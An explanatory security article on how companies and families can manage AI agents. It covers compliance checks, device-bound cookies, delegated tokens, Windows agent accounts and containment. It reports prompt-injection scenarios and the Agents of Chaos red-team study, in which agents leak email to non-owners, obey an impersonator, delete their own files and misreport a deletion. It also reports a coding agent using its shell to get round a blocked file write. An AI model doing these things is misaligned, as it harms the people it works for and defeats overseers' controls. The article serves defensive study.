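Microsoft splits the device-trust decision between Intune, which manages a company's devices, and Entra, which handles logins. Suppose Maria's company gives her a new Windows laptop. The laptop enrols in Intune and registers in Entra, so the company can recognise it later. Intune then sends it a compliance policy, a list of conditions the company has chosen. The laptop periodically reports its state, and Intune marks it compliant or non-compliant. When Maria opens her email, Entra checks that status using a set of rules called Conditional Access and lets her in or blocks her.

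Most of the conditions protect against theft and malware. Microsoft's *Device compliance settings for Windows in Intune* lists disk encryption, a minimum Windows version, an active firewall and up-to-date antivirus software. A company can also require Secure Boot, which stops the laptop from starting if someone has tampered with its core software. A company that uses Microsoft's Defender security software can block laptops where Defender has found threats above a chosen level. The Australian Signals Directorate's template, *Windows 10/11 compliance policy*, requires encryption, Secure Boot, a check on drivers and system files, and a minimum Windows version. None of the built-in Windows conditions covers AI agents or browser extensions.

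The verdict can also be out of date. The stricter of Intune's two encryption checks uses a measurement taken when the laptop last started. A laptop that stops reporting can keep its last verdict for 30 days by default, and ASD notes that a company can give a failing device a grace period before blocking it. An enrolled device with no policy counts as compliant by default, though Microsoft advises anyone using Conditional Access to change that setting.

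Even a recent device check describes only the laptop, and the login shows only whose session it is. Neither could show that Maria hadn't meant for her agent to email the salary file.

### Sessions tied to one device

Better logins don't change this. Helme (2026) points out in *Device Bound Session Credentials* that the website issues a cookie after login, however strong the password, code or passkey, and anyone who steals the cookie can act as the user. Infostealer malware collects these cookies for that reason.

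Device-bound sessions make a stolen cookie much less useful. At login, the browser creates a pair of keys in the computer's security chip, and the private key can't leave the machine. The website issues only short-lived cookies. To get a new one, the browser has to prove it still has the private key, so a thief who copies a cookie to another computer soon loses access.

*Protecting Cookies with Device Bound Session Credentials* (Ackerman, Rubery and Ehinger, 2026) announced the feature for Chrome on Windows in April and reported a significant reduction in session theft at Google, but gave no figure. *Sur Mac, Google renforce Chrome contre le vol de cookie de session* (Belfiore, 2026) reported in August that Google was extending it to Macs. Websites must also add support, and few seem to have done so. The web-security service Report URI has offered it at every login since 1 September, and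 Helme believes the service is one of the first sites outside Google to do this (*We rolled out Device Bound Session Credentials to every Report URI login*, 2026).

Companies that use Entra have a similar option. Microsoft's *Token Protection* (2026) covers its email, file-sharing and Teams services, though support on Macs was still in preview in August.

Binding cookies to a device does help against one kind of attack on agents. If a planted instruction gets a command-line agent to copy Maria's device-bound browser cookies to an attacker, the stolen copies will soon stop working. The mechanism covers only browser sessions, so it doesn't protect the SSH keys and service tokens on her laptop.

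Binding a session to a device doesn't stop an agent from misusing that session on Maria's own laptop. If a cookie expires while a browser agent is working, the browser proves it has the key, gets a new cookie, and the agent carries on. W3C's *Device Bound Session Credentials* (2025), the draft standard, excludes this case and warns that the ability to sign with the key "will likely still be available for any program running as the user". It also doesn't guarantee anything about the state of the device.

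According to the draft, one benefit is that malware has to act on the victim's own machine, where defenders can detect it more easily. But an agent that obeys a planted instruction is already running on that machine, possibly with the company's approval.

### Microsoft's check for installed AI apps

Microsoft's *A guide to governing local AI agents with Intune* (17 November 2026) explains how a company can consider installed AI software when deciding whether a device is compliant. Burgerhout (2026), in *Microsoft Ignite 2026*, describes this as "the compliance-to-Conditional-Access chain we already use" with a new input.

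An administrator starts with an inventory of the apps on each laptop. According to Microsoft, the inventory tool reads Windows' uninstall records and gets a list of Microsoft Store apps from the system's package manager. It covers only Windows devices enrolled in Intune and joined to Entra, and it collects nothing until the company assigns a policy that turns it on. The administrator then copies an unwanted app's identifier into a software compliance policy. If Intune finds that app on a laptop, it marks the laptop non-compliant, and Conditional Access can block the laptop.

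*Software Compliance Policy In Intune Helps Detect And Block Unauthorized AI Agents* (Nair, 2026) uses ChatGPT Desktop as its example of an unauthorized app. An employee who has the app loses access and is asked to uninstall it, then regains access after removing it and passing a new check.

The block covers the whole laptop, even while the agent is idle. KBY Technologies' *Intune Software Compliance Policy for AI Agents* points out that installing one app can therefore cut someone off from email, files and Teams. If Maria installed ChatGPT Desktop out of curiosity and never opened it, she would lose access just like a colleague who used it to run Codex all day. The company also couldn't use this policy to ban Codex but keep the chatbot, because both are in the same app.

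Such a blunt rule is defensible. An always-on agent may start on a schedule and find files that Maria downloaded while it was idle, so blocking access beforehand is safer than reacting once the agent is running. But Conditional Access protects only the company's online services. The agent can still read company files already on the laptop and send them elsewhere.

The larger weakness is what the policy can't select. It looks for installed apps, not agents, and the preview excludes three forms that agents often take:

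- Editor extensions, which programmers add to the program they write code in.
- npm packages, which programmers install with a command.
- Standalone executables, which run without an installer.

Command-line agents often come as npm packages or standalone executables, so the policy could catch ChatGPT Desktop on an accountant's laptop but miss the command-line version of Codex on an engineer's. A mistake by Codex might do more damage, because command-line agents usually have access to their owner's SSH keys and tokens.

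Browser agents are a problem too. Claude in Chrome is a browser extension, so it wouldn't appear in an inventory of Windows apps. Gemini is part of Chrome, so a company could restrict it through this policy only by banning Chrome. Companies can control both through browser settings, but that is a separate system with its own gaps.

The policy needs upkeep even for the apps it covers. Some agents run inside several apps, and each app needs its own entry. A Store app's identifier normally includes a version number, so administrators may also have to check that its entry still works after an update.

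Microsoft can already recognise more agents than this compliance policy can block. *Manage And Monitor 40 Local AI Agents In Microsoft 365 Admin Centre* (Nair, 2026) describes an inventory of 40 local agents, and Microsoft's new containment policy covers the command-line versions of Codex and GitHub Copilot, which Defender can identify. The compliance policy may well expand to cover more agents. For now, an employee who loses access could replace the desktop app with a command-line agent. The device would then pass the compliance check, but the company would have less information than before.

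### How common are unapproved agents at work?

Microsoft's *80% of Fortune 500 use active AI agents* (2026) reports that 29 percent of employees have used unapproved AI agents for work. That figure comes from a survey of more than 1,700 data security professionals, which Microsoft commissioned from the research agency Hypothesis Group.

Another Microsoft summary says instead that 29 percent of employees "report using" such agents. That is misleading, because the survey's respondents were data security professionals, not a sample of employees in general. They may have been reporting their own use or estimating their colleagues' use. Microsoft also sells tools for finding unapproved agents. The survey is reasonable evidence that security staff see a problem, but weak evidence for the 29 percent figure.

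Other 2026 surveys cover AI tools in general. *Several workers admit to using ChatGPT and similar tools secretly* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported in June that two-thirds of office workers admitted secretly using banned AI tools. *Companies are bringing in more AI than ever* (Hale, 2026) reported in October that half of workers use unapproved tools every month. *Four in Five AI Tools Run with No IT Oversight, Research Finds* (Muncaster, 2026) covers a report by the security company Reco, whose headline figure is a share of tools instead of people.

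Many of these tools are probably chatbots in a browser tab, which can't open a file or click a button by themselves. People clearly use AI at work without permission, but none of these surveys shows how many company laptops have an unapproved agent.

### Two laptops with the same verdict

An approved agent can still be much riskier on one laptop than on another. Suppose Maria and her colleague Tom both use a browser agent and a command-line agent that the company has approved, and both laptops pass every check.

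| | Maria's laptop | Tom's laptop | Covered by Intune's built-in Windows conditions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption, Windows version, antivirus | Meets the conditions | Meets the conditions | Yes |
| Agent mode | Asks before sensitive actions | Acts without asking | No |
| Browser extensions | None besides the agent | One that can alter the page that commands the agent | No |
| Stored secrets | None that the agents can read | Keys to the company's servers | No |

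If a planted instruction misleads Maria's agent, she may still be able to refuse the action. On Tom's laptop, the command-line agent could use the server keys without asking him. A malicious update to his extension might also let an attacker send commands directly to the browser agent.

A company can close part of this gap itself. Intune supports custom compliance checks on Windows and some versions of Linux, so an administrator could write one that looks for risky extensions or reads an agent's settings file. But somebody would have to maintain a check for every agent, and Tom could change the mode a minute after the check ran. Enforcing a setting, such as a list of allowed extensions, is better than checking it afterwards, where the company can do so. Stored secrets are harder to check for, since they may be in any file.

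### Personal computers and phones

Maria's home computer isn't enrolled, so the company gets no compliance verdict on it. The company can refuse access from any device without a good verdict, or let her read her work email at home and accept that it knows nothing about the agents there. Microsoft acknowledges that some organisations aren't ready to require compliant devices for everyone and suggests they could start with administrators. If the company doesn't require a compliant device for Maria, an agent in her home browser could use her work email without any device check.

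Blocking the home computer from company services doesn't fully separate it from the work laptop. Weizman's attack on Claude Dispatch showed that a browser on one computer could send tasks to a desktop agent on another. If the agent on the work laptop opened a company service to carry out such a task, Conditional Access would check the work laptop, find it healthy, and have no information about the home computer that sent the task.

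On phones, companies can protect individual apps instead of the whole device. Intune's app protection policies work on iPhones, iPads and Android devices, whether or not the device is enrolled. They can require a PIN to open a work app, restrict copying and pasting, and stop people saving work files to personal storage. Microsoft says the employer can't see personal data or access the device.

This is a good way to keep company email out of an unapproved AI app, since Maria couldn't paste a message into it. It is less useful once the company has approved an AI app and the app holds work data. The policy can limit which other apps receive the data, but it probably wouldn't stop an agent in the approved app from emailing the wrong person through Maria's work account. The app's developer also must build in support for these policies, so the company has to check each AI app for that support before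 relying on the policies.

### What a useful signal would contain

The payroll system can't determine from a list of installed apps whether to trust a particular request. It would need information about whether Maria or an agent sent the request, which agent it was, and who gave it the task. It would also help to record whether the agent was acting without approval and whether it had read anything from outside the company during the task. Trail of Bits' proposed list of the sites whose content has entered an agent's conversation could provide some of the information about outside content.

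With this information, the payroll system could let Maria's agent open her payslip at the start of a task but refuse once the agent had read a supplier's invoice. Maria could still open the payslip herself. The information would have to come with each request, whereas a compliance verdict applies to everything the laptop does until the next verdict replaces it. Giving the agent its own company identity would help, as long as the agent used that identity instead of Maria's session.

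If the signal were a full record of what the agent had read, it would reveal a lot about Maria's day to her employer, especially on a personal computer. A simple mark for "has read outside content" would reveal much less, but a strict rule based on it would block a lot of ordinary work, as Trail of Bits' rule would.

### Can the company believe the laptop?

An instruction planted in an invoice can mislead an agent without changing any of its program files, so a laptop could still correctly report that it was running a genuine copy of an approved agent. Intune's strongest evidence comes from attestation, in which a security chip helps to prove what software the laptop loaded at startup. That evidence is hard to fake, but the agent reads the invoice long after startup, so the attestation record would be the same whether or not the agent followed the instruction.

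Malware in Maria's account could make the report false. It could change any file she can change, including an agent's settings file, so a check might wrongly show that the agent asks for approval. It could normally also edit the records Windows keeps of apps she installed just for herself.

Security software with higher privileges is more reliable because it can watch which files and connections an agent actually uses. Microsoft offers something similar, but it requires Defender to be the laptop's active antivirus program (Nair, 2026, *Securing AI Agents With Runtime Protection Using Microsoft Defender And Intune*). Malware in an ordinary account can't easily turn such software off, but it may be able to if Maria uses an administrator account.

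An attacker who controls Windows itself could give the security software false information. Secure Boot and the checks on system files make that harder but can't rule it out. Device-bound sessions have a similar weakness. According to the W3C draft, an attacker who controls the browser at login can tie the new session to their own key.

A company can still act on a report that a laptop has a problem, since an attacker has little reason to make the laptop look worse than it is. A report that the laptop is healthy deserves less weight, especially for a service as sensitive as payroll. For such services, the company should also check records on its own servers, such as an email's recipient and attachments, because malware on the laptop can't alter those records after the email is sent.

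## Whose authority does an agent carry, especially on a shared computer?

An agent on a laptop usually carries the authority of whoever logged in. That is why neither Maria nor her employer could prove from the mail service's records whether she had sent the salary file herself.

Security engineers call the missing property non-repudiation, which means the evidence of who took an action is strong enough that they can't credibly deny it later. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post from August 2026, warns that agents undermine it when they run commands under a person's account. It also warns against giving agents personal passwords, which security staff have always told people not to share. The problem is worst for payments and health information, where an organisation may have to prove who did what.

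### What the log records

Suppose Maria's agent opens a salary spreadsheet on the company's file server. It could use Maria's account, its own agent account, or a delegated token, which is a digital pass that names both Maria and the agent.

| The agent uses | What the server records | What the server checks |
|---|---|---|
| Maria's account | Maria opened the file at 10:14 | May Maria read this file? |
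| An agent account | Agent 12 opened the file at 10:14 | May Agent 12 read this file? |
| A delegated token | Agent 12, acting for Maria, opened the file at 10:14 | May Maria read this file, and may Agent 12 read it for her? |

Letting the agent use Maria's account takes no setup, which is probably why it is so common. The server can't apply a stricter rule to the agent because it can't distinguish the agent's requests from Maria's.

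Giving the agent its own account corrects the log and lets the company keep the agent away from files that Maria is allowed to read. But it can create a new confused deputy. Suppose the payroll department has an agent whose account can open salary files, and Tom, who isn't allowed to see them, asks it to compare two engineers' pay. The server checks the agent's account, not Tom's, and opens the file, much as Tymshare's system let the compiler overwrite the billing records.

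With a delegated token, the server could also check Tom's permissions and refuse. This is the best of these arrangements for an agent that serves several people, provided the server checks both names. If it checks only the person's name, it will treat the agent as Maria, as before.

Jones and colleagues recommend giving agents limited-access tokens that a company can revoke, instead of a user's lasting credentials. They also want each agent action to carry a cryptographic tag so investigators can identify it later and reverse it if necessary.

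### How a delegated token works

Most proposals for delegated tokens build on OAuth, the standard behind many consent pages. An approved app gets a token with limited access without receiving the user's password. Services can usually identify the app a token belongs to, but one app may run many agents.

*OAuth 2.0 Extension* (Senarath and Dissanayaka, 2025) proposes a way to name the agent as well. The app sends Maria to a login page with a request that identifies the agent. If she approves, the login server gives the app a one-time code. To exchange the code for a token, the app must also present a credential showing that the agent is the one she approved.

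They submitted this as a draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. Anyone can submit a draft, and it lapses after about six months unless someone updates it. This one expired in February 2026, but others have followed:

- McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, points out that OAuth already has a field for the party acting on someone's behalf, but that different kinds of token have no consistent way of using it. The draft proposes one. It was due to expire on 1 November.
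- Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework*, combine evidence of the user's consent with delegation through a chain of several agents. The authors work at Alibaba, Cisco and Okta, and the draft runs until January 2027.
- Kumar (2026), in *OAuth Profile for Delegated AI Agent Authorization*, adds no new fields. It ties each token to one service and one holder, so a thief couldn't simply use a copy, and it runs until March 2027.

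These drafts overlap a good deal. A company that controls its own login server, agents and file server could build a similar system now. But until the industry agrees on a format, an unfamiliar website may not be able to process a token that names both Maria and her agent.

A delegated token is also reliable evidence of consent only if the user personally approved it. If a browser agent clicks Approve, the token will record consent that Maria never gave.

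### NIST is still collecting comments

NIST began work on agent identity in February 2026 with a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). The paper consists mostly of questions about how a system should handle an agent acting "on behalf of" somebody, how to bind an agent's identity to a person's, and how to keep records of the agent's actions that nobody can alter unnoticed.

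The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, a notice for a 10 November session. NIST has published a summary of them, but its *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* still lists the project's status as "Soliciting Comments". (SI stands for Super Intelligence, the US administration's term for AI.) NIST plans to build a demonstration and eventually publish a practice guide, but it has not yet published a project description.

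The project also covers only businesses and public agencies for now. Booth and colleagues leave agents that belong to individuals for a possible later stage. Those are harder because a shop's website has no control over the identity of a customer's agent, and if the customer has given the agent a password, the shop may not be able to tell the agent from the customer. The FIDO Alliance, the group behind passkeys, is working on credentials for agents that link to a user's identity, but NIST says this work is in its early phases. It adds that people will keep sharing passwords unless the secure method is also easy.

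### Agent accounts in Windows

Windows has the most detailed published design for agent accounts on an ordinary computer. Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (October 2025) announced it for Copilot Actions, an agent that clicks and types in Windows programs. The agent gets its own standard account, without administrator rights, and the user shares files with it much as they would with another person who uses the same computer. Microsoft also requires agents that integrate with Windows to be digitally signed by a trusted publisher, so that it can block malicious agents.

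The feature is off until an administrator turns it on. The agent then works in what Microsoft calls an agent workspace, a separate session with its own desktop, while the person keeps using theirs. Windows treats the agent as another user, so somebody shutting down the computer may see the warning "Someone else is still using this PC."

An agent account has limited access to the user's own files. According to Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025), an agent can ask for six folders: Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos. In the first preview, turning the feature on was enough to let an agent read and change the files there. In a later preview build, Windows asks for consent by default, and the user can choose a setting for each agent:

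- Allow always: the agent can use the folders whenever it needs them.
- Ask every time: Windows asks the user whenever the agent needs them.
- Never allow: Windows refuses.

Each choice seems to cover all six folders together. If Maria wants the agent to read an invoice in Downloads, she also has to share Documents, where she may keep the salary file. She could avoid this by moving sensitive files elsewhere, but most people keep their work in these folders.

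For data outside the six folders, the arrangement is a large improvement on running the agent as Maria. Browser cookies and SSH keys are normally stored elsewhere in the user's profile, so an agent that can access only those folders can't copy them.

On the web, the agent's actions may still be recorded as Maria's. If she logs in to her webmail inside the agent's workspace so that it can send messages, the mail service will record them under her name. To avoid that, the agent needs an identity that the mail service recognises. Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) describes agent sessions that can run under either a local identity or a company identity from Entra. Windows attributes everything in the session to that identity. A local identity should be enough to separate the agent's file changes from Maria's on her laptop, but an online service would need a company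 identity.

All of this still appears to be in preview. Microsoft's *Preparing for what's next* (2025) said in November 2025 that the agent workspace was in private preview, and its support page, last updated that December, calls the setting experimental. The sessions with local or company identities were due for an early preview in June 2026, at first only for agents that don't need an interactive desktop. In November 2026, Burgerhout found that almost everything Microsoft had just announced for managing Windows devices and their agents was in preview or private preview.

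Many agents may never use a separate account. Microsoft's *Build and run agents locally on Windows* gives the example of a coding agent that runs in the developer's own session, where Windows can tag the programs the agent starts. These tags should help an investigator identify the agent's changes. But they only label actions, so the agent keeps the developer's access unless a separate rule restricts it.

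### Sharing a computer with separate accounts

Suppose Maria and her teenage son Leo each have an account on their family's Windows computer, and Maria is the administrator. When she turns on the agent features, Windows turns them on for everyone who uses the computer. She can't enable them only for her own account.

Leo's agent doesn't get access to Maria's six folders, but an agent account can use any folder open to every logged-in user, such as the public folders Windows provides for sharing. If the family keeps scanned passports there, both agents can read them. Leo could already open those scans, but his agent may be more likely than he is to follow a web page's instruction to send them to a stranger.

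If the agents can also write to the shared folder, one could pass an instruction to the other. Leo's agent might save a web page there that contains a planted instruction, and Maria's agent might read the page a week later while tidying up. The log would show which agent saved the file and which one read it, but not that the instruction came from a website.

A school has the same problem with many more users. A technician who turns on the features for one teacher on a classroom computer turns them on for every pupil who logs in. Agents can also use any program the school has installed for all users. Microsoft suggests installing programs for specific users or agents instead, which is sensible but gives the technician much more to maintain. Before turning anything on, the school should check which folders are open to everybody, since people tend to set those up once and forget them.

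One of Microsoft's stated principles is that an administrator shouldn't have special access to an agent that acts for somebody else. On a family computer, this would mean that Maria couldn't use her administrator rights to direct Leo's agent or read what he had told it. But this is a design goal, and Microsoft doesn't explain how Windows would enforce it.

### One login for everybody

When people share a login, giving an agent its own account doesn't show which of them it acted for. At a clinic's front desk, three receptionists may share a login called "Reception" because switching accounts takes too long with patients waiting. If an agent on that computer sends a patient's letter to the wrong address, a separate agent account can show that the agent sent it, and a delegated token would show that it did so for Reception. Neither would identify the receptionist who gave the task, because all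 three use the same login.

The clinic had this problem before it had an agent, but an agent makes it harder to work around. A manager could once check the rota to see who was at the desk when the letter went out. An agent may send the letter an hour after someone assigned the task, or on a schedule an employee created before leaving the clinic.

Consent is also weaker on a shared login. If one receptionist chooses "Allow always", the setting presumably still applies to the others, who may not know that the agent can read their downloads. A temporary worker in a shop might find that the agent on the office computer can already place orders with suppliers, because the owner logged it in months ago. The agent's memory may also include earlier users' conversations.

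The best remedy is probably to give each person a quick login, such as tapping a badge on a reader. The agent can then start each task for a known person and stop when that person logs out. If individual logins aren't practical, the shared computer should have an agent with very little access and no memory between tasks, or no agent at all.

Even large companies can lose track of who is responsible for an agent. Microsoft (2026) says organisations have registered more than 50 million agents in Agent 365, its management system, since May, and that there are new questions, including who owns each agent. Enterprise Security Tech's report on guidance from CISA and its partners quotes a recommendation that every agent have a human owner who approves what it may do. For the front desk, the owner would have to be a named person, such as the practice manager.

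### When several people message one agent

People can also message the same always-on agent, such as OpenClaw, without sharing a computer. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when some of them are not the agent's owner.

In one experiment, six OpenClaw agents each ran on a separate virtual machine, with email, persistent memory, the chat service Discord, and permission to run any command. Four used the model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had an owner, who configured and controlled it. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers talked to the agents and tried to make them misbehave, often as non-owners.

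The agents did most of what non-owners asked, as long as it didn't look harmful. The two Claude agents listed, created and transferred files for a researcher who wasn't their owner. Ash, one of the Kimi agents, gave a non-owner a list of 124 emails after he said he was in a hurry. It then gave him the full text of nine emails that had nothing to do with him.

Another agent, Jarvis, managed the mailbox of a fictional owner. It refused to give a non-owner the social security number in one of the emails, but when he asked for the whole email, Jarvis sent it with the number and bank details still in it. The agent recognised a suspicious question but didn't check whether this person should see the owner's mail.

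Non-owners could also use up the owner's resources. One asked the Claude agents to remember all their conversations with her, and each agent started a file that grew with every exchange. She then sent more than ten emails with attachments of about 10 megabytes, until the mail server stopped working. The agents did not warn the owner.

In the most serious failure, a researcher changed his Discord display name to match that of Ash's owner. In a channel where he and Ash had already talked, Ash noticed that his permanent user ID did not match the owner's and refused his requests. He then opened a new private channel, where Ash had no record of the earlier conversation and accepted him as the owner. Ash followed his instructions to delete its memory and configuration files, change its name and give him administrative access.

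In another test, a non-owner persuaded Ash to help write rules for the chat server and to keep a link to them in its memory. The rules were in an online document that the non-owner could edit. He later added "holidays" on which agents had to behave in particular ways, and Ash complied. It tried to persuade other agents to shut down, and it removed people from the server when he listed them as banned.

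Some attacks failed. One agent rejected more than 14 variations on messages disguised as system commands, and another refused to forge an email's sender. Jarvis also refused to alter stored emails directly, although it could have. The two Claude agents both rejected an email from somebody who claimed to be their real owner and said an impostor had taken over the owner's accounts. However, they checked the story by asking the owner on Discord, through an account the impostor would have controlled if the story were true.

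Shapira and colleagues looked for which failures were possible and didn't estimate how often each one happens. Several researchers tried and failed to impersonate Ash's owner before one succeeded. The agents also had far more freedom than a careful company would allow, and both OpenClaw and the models have changed since February.

Better models may not fix the main weakness, though. The agents handled requests that looked like attacks well, but did badly with those that looked like ordinary office work. Listing files or forwarding an email is harmless when the owner asks but may be a serious leak when anyone else does, so the agent needs to know who is asking. According to Shapira and colleagues, agents tend instead to satisfy whoever speaks most urgently, recently or forcefully. OpenClaw's standing instructions identify the model's owner, but the model can't reliably check whether a message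 comes from that person.

### Whose instructions and memory to keep apart

The software around the model can check who sent a message. Discord attaches the sender's permanent ID to every message, so a program could look up the sender before the model reads anything and switch off the tools that person isn't allowed to use. Shapira and colleagues suggest putting the owner's ID in the agent's instructions, which would help, but the model would still have to apply the rule. A check outside the model would also have worked in the new private channel, because it wouldn't depend on the agent's memory.

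Suppose Maria's family shares one agent in a group chat. Only Maria should be able to change its standing rules, its permissions or the files it loads as instructions. Her son Leo could make only a limited set of requests, such as adding an event to the calendar. If he writes that Maria has agreed to a purchase, the agent should check with her, because only she can approve it. The agent should never take its rules from a document that anyone other than Maria can edit.

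Memory needs similar treatment. If Maria asks the agent to order Leo's birthday present, and Leo then asks what she has been buying, an agent with one memory for everybody may tell him. Researchers have found leaks between users in four agents. It would be safer to give each person a separate memory, plus a shared one for things like the calendar, and to load only the sender's memory and the shared one for each message. The model then can't reveal Maria's order to Leo, because her memory isn't loaded when he asks.

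In a group chat, the agent also has to consider who will read the answer. If Maria asks about the present in front of everyone, the software should load only what everyone there is allowed to know. A model can't always work this out by itself. Ash once posted in a public channel that it would reply "silently via email only", which revealed that there was a secret.

For data held elsewhere, the agent should use the authority of the person who asked. If opening the mailbox had required a delegated token naming the non-owner, the mail service could have refused Jarvis access, however persuasive the non-owner was.

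These limits make a shared agent less convenient. A family may want one that remembers everything and can tell Leo that Maria is running late. But Maria can put that message in the shared memory on purpose. That is better than hoping the agent guesses correctly what to keep from whom.

### What a separate identity can't show

A separate account identifies the agent, but it doesn't show whether an action came from the user's request or from injected text. If Maria's agent had had its own identity and a delegated token in the invoice case, the log would accurately record that Agent 12 sent the salary file while acting for Maria, but the entry would be the same if she had asked for the email. According to Enterprise Security Tech, CISA and its partners recommend giving each agent a distinct identity but also warn that a compromised agent can look legitimate in the records.

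The separate identity would still have been useful, because the company could have denied the agent access to the salary file, or at least known to examine the agent's message history instead of only questioning Maria. That history would contain the invoice's text, which is much better evidence than the log entry. Booth and colleagues say NIST may explore this kind of tracking, covering both the user's prompts and the data an agent takes in.

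Even a complete history may not show what caused an action, because the model produces each action from all the text it has received. The cause is fairly obvious in the invoice case, but it would be much less obvious if Maria had asked the agent to "send the supplier whatever they need" and the invoice had contained a request for the wrong file. An investigator could run the task again without the invoice, but a different result wouldn't prove that the invoice was the cause, because an agent may act differently from one run to the next anyway.

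Asking the agent for its reasons isn't reliable either. Ash reported deleting a confidential email when it had only reset its own mail program, and its owner found the email still in the online mailbox. So the record has to come from the operating system or the service that performed the action. Microsoft plans for Windows to check agents' own logs against an audit log that reveals tampering.

Separate identities may also give dishonest people an excuse. An employee who wants to leak the salary file could ask the agent to send it and then blame a document the agent had read. To rule that out, the company would have to log what the employee typed as well as what the agent did. On a family computer, the same kind of log would let whoever controls it read everyone else's requests.

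## How well can the operating system contain an agent?

An operating system can reliably keep an agent away from files and network destinations, as long as every route to them passes through the system's checks. It has much less control over how the agent uses the access it has, and it usually can't separate the people, tasks and secrets that one agent handles.

Containment means that something outside the agent enforces limits on its access to files, the network and other resources. Giving the agent its own account is a mild form of containment. Stronger forms also restrict which programs, memory and hardware the agent shares with its user.

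### From process limits to virtual machines

| Level | What is enforced | What enforces it | What stays shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process limits | Access only to listed files and network destinations | The operating system's kernel | The user's session and the kernel |
| Separate session | A separate account, desktop, clipboard and input | The kernel | The kernel and any folders open to both accounts |
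| Small virtual machine | A separate, minimal operating system | A hypervisor | The hardware, the hypervisor and anything passed in |
| Full virtual machine | A separate, complete operating system with its own programs | A hypervisor | The hardware, the hypervisor and anything passed in |

The kernel, the core of the operating system, handles every program's requests for files and connections. With process limits, the kernel checks each request from the agent's code against a list. The checks add little delay, and Microsoft recommends process limits for coding agents, whose users want quick responses.

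A separate session also stops the agent from typing into the user's windows or reading the user's clipboard. Microsoft suggests it for agents that need their own desktop or run many programs for a long time. The user and the agent still share a kernel, so a serious flaw in it could let the agent's code escape the session.

A virtual machine runs its own kernel, kept apart from the main system by a hypervisor, which is software that divides the hardware between operating systems. Malicious code that takes over that kernel still has to get past the hypervisor to reach the main system. Microsoft cites research on models learning to escape sandboxes as a reason to offer small virtual machines, which start from a much lighter image than full ones. The small machines were still on its roadmap for Windows in June 2026.

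The advantage of a full virtual machine over a small one is that it can hold a whole desktop with separate programs and accounts, so the agent has less need to access the user's own. It isn't necessarily harder to escape, since both rely on a hypervisor.

None of these levels protects what the user shares with the agent. If Maria gives the agent internet access and the folder that holds the salary file, the invoice attack can succeed inside a full virtual machine just as it did on her desktop.

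### Microsoft Execution Containers

Microsoft Execution Containers, or MXC, lets developers apply several of these levels through one set of rules. eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Execution Containers GA* (2026) reported its general release for Windows 11 in October. In November, Microsoft described how a company can use its Intune management system to cap the access that an agent gets:

1. An administrator sets a ceiling. For each folder, the choice is no access, read-only, or read and write. The administrator also decides whether the agent may connect to services on the same computer or to outside ones.
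2. When the agent starts a task, it asks Windows for a container with the access it wants.
3. Windows compares the request with the ceiling.
4. If the request is within the ceiling, Windows grants it. If the request goes beyond the ceiling, Windows refuses it and gives the agent enough information to ask for less.

In Microsoft's example, a company lets an agent work in a project's code folder but denies it access to a folder of credentials. If an injected instruction then leads the agent to try to copy an access key from that folder, Windows blocks the attempt.

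But if the ceiling allows access to the whole code folder and outside connections, an agent that requests both for every task will get both, even for a task that needs only one file and no network. How closely the container fits the task therefore depends on what the developer has the agent request.

Coverage is also narrow so far. The Intune policy applies only to process containers, the lightest level, and only to agents that use MXC and that Microsoft's Defender software can identify. The first two such agents are the command-line versions of GitHub Copilot and OpenAI's Codex. An administrator can apply one ceiling to "all known MXC-enabled agents", but not to agents whose developers haven't adopted MXC. A home computer outside Intune has no company ceiling, although a developer can still contain the agent there.

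Containment also depends on which parts of an agent run inside the container. In June, Microsoft said that GitHub Copilot's command-line agent used MXC to restrict code that the model had written and then run. If an agent opens files with a built-in tool that runs outside the container, the container's file rules won't apply.

MXC has matured quickly. On the project page for the June preview, Microsoft warned that some of the policies the preview generated were too permissive and that "no MXC profiles should be treated as security boundaries currently". It promised to fix those policies before a wider release. On Windows, the preview also couldn't yet block a named folder or filter connections by host. The November policy can block folders.

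Even after general release, it is unclear whether Microsoft will treat every escape from a container as a flaw it must repair, as it does with breaches of the separation between user accounts. The management controls are even newer. In October, *Microsoft's AI-Powered Windows Strategy* (Millward, 2026) reported that the Intune policies would follow "soon", and in mid-November Burgerhout described Intune's controls for local agents as a preview.

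### Coding agents on macOS and Linux

The equivalent tools on macOS and Linux are older. Seatbelt, part of macOS, checks a program's requests against a profile of what it may do. Bubblewrap, on Linux, starts a program with a restricted view of the file system. MXC can use both. In the June preview, its support for Bubblewrap was stable, but its support for Seatbelt was experimental, and on macOS it couldn't send an agent's traffic through a filtering proxy.

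Linux offers more choices. InfoQ (2026) describes Guardian Shell, which uses several of the kernel's security features to apply a separate policy to each agent without changing the agent's code. Other Linux tools put an extra kernel-like layer or a small virtual machine around a program. InfoQ concluded in June that no single security model for agents dominated.

Coding agents also differ in how much they rely on the operating system. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared the command-line agents Claude Code, Codex and Gemini. In some runs, a script issued each agent's tool calls, which showed what the software would block regardless of the model's choices. In others, the same OpenAI model chose the actions for all three agents, usually in five runs per test.

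| | Claude Code | Codex | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default check on writing outside the project folder | Asks the user | Kernel sandbox | File tool refuses |
| File tool in bypass mode | Writes | Writes | Refuses |
| Shell command in bypass mode | Writes | Writes | Writes |
| Runs in which the model reached an internal server | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

Bypass mode turns off the usual approvals and, in Codex, the sandbox too. The third row therefore shows only that nothing replaces Codex's sandbox when the user turns it off, not that the sandbox fails.

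Gemini's result better illustrates why the location of a check matters. Its file tool blocked writes outside the project folder even in bypass mode. But the model also had a shell tool, and in all five runs it used that tool to write the file, four times after the file tool had blocked the write. No attacker was involved. The model wrote the file to finish its task. A kernel sandbox around the whole agent would have blocked the write from either tool.

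The same gap exists for the network. The web-fetching tools in Claude Code and Gemini check which server they are about to contact, but a shell command in any of the three agents could reach an internal server. Codex has no web-fetching tool, so its model used the shell. Claude Code's zero is weak evidence about its containment, because its model never tried to reach the server in those runs.
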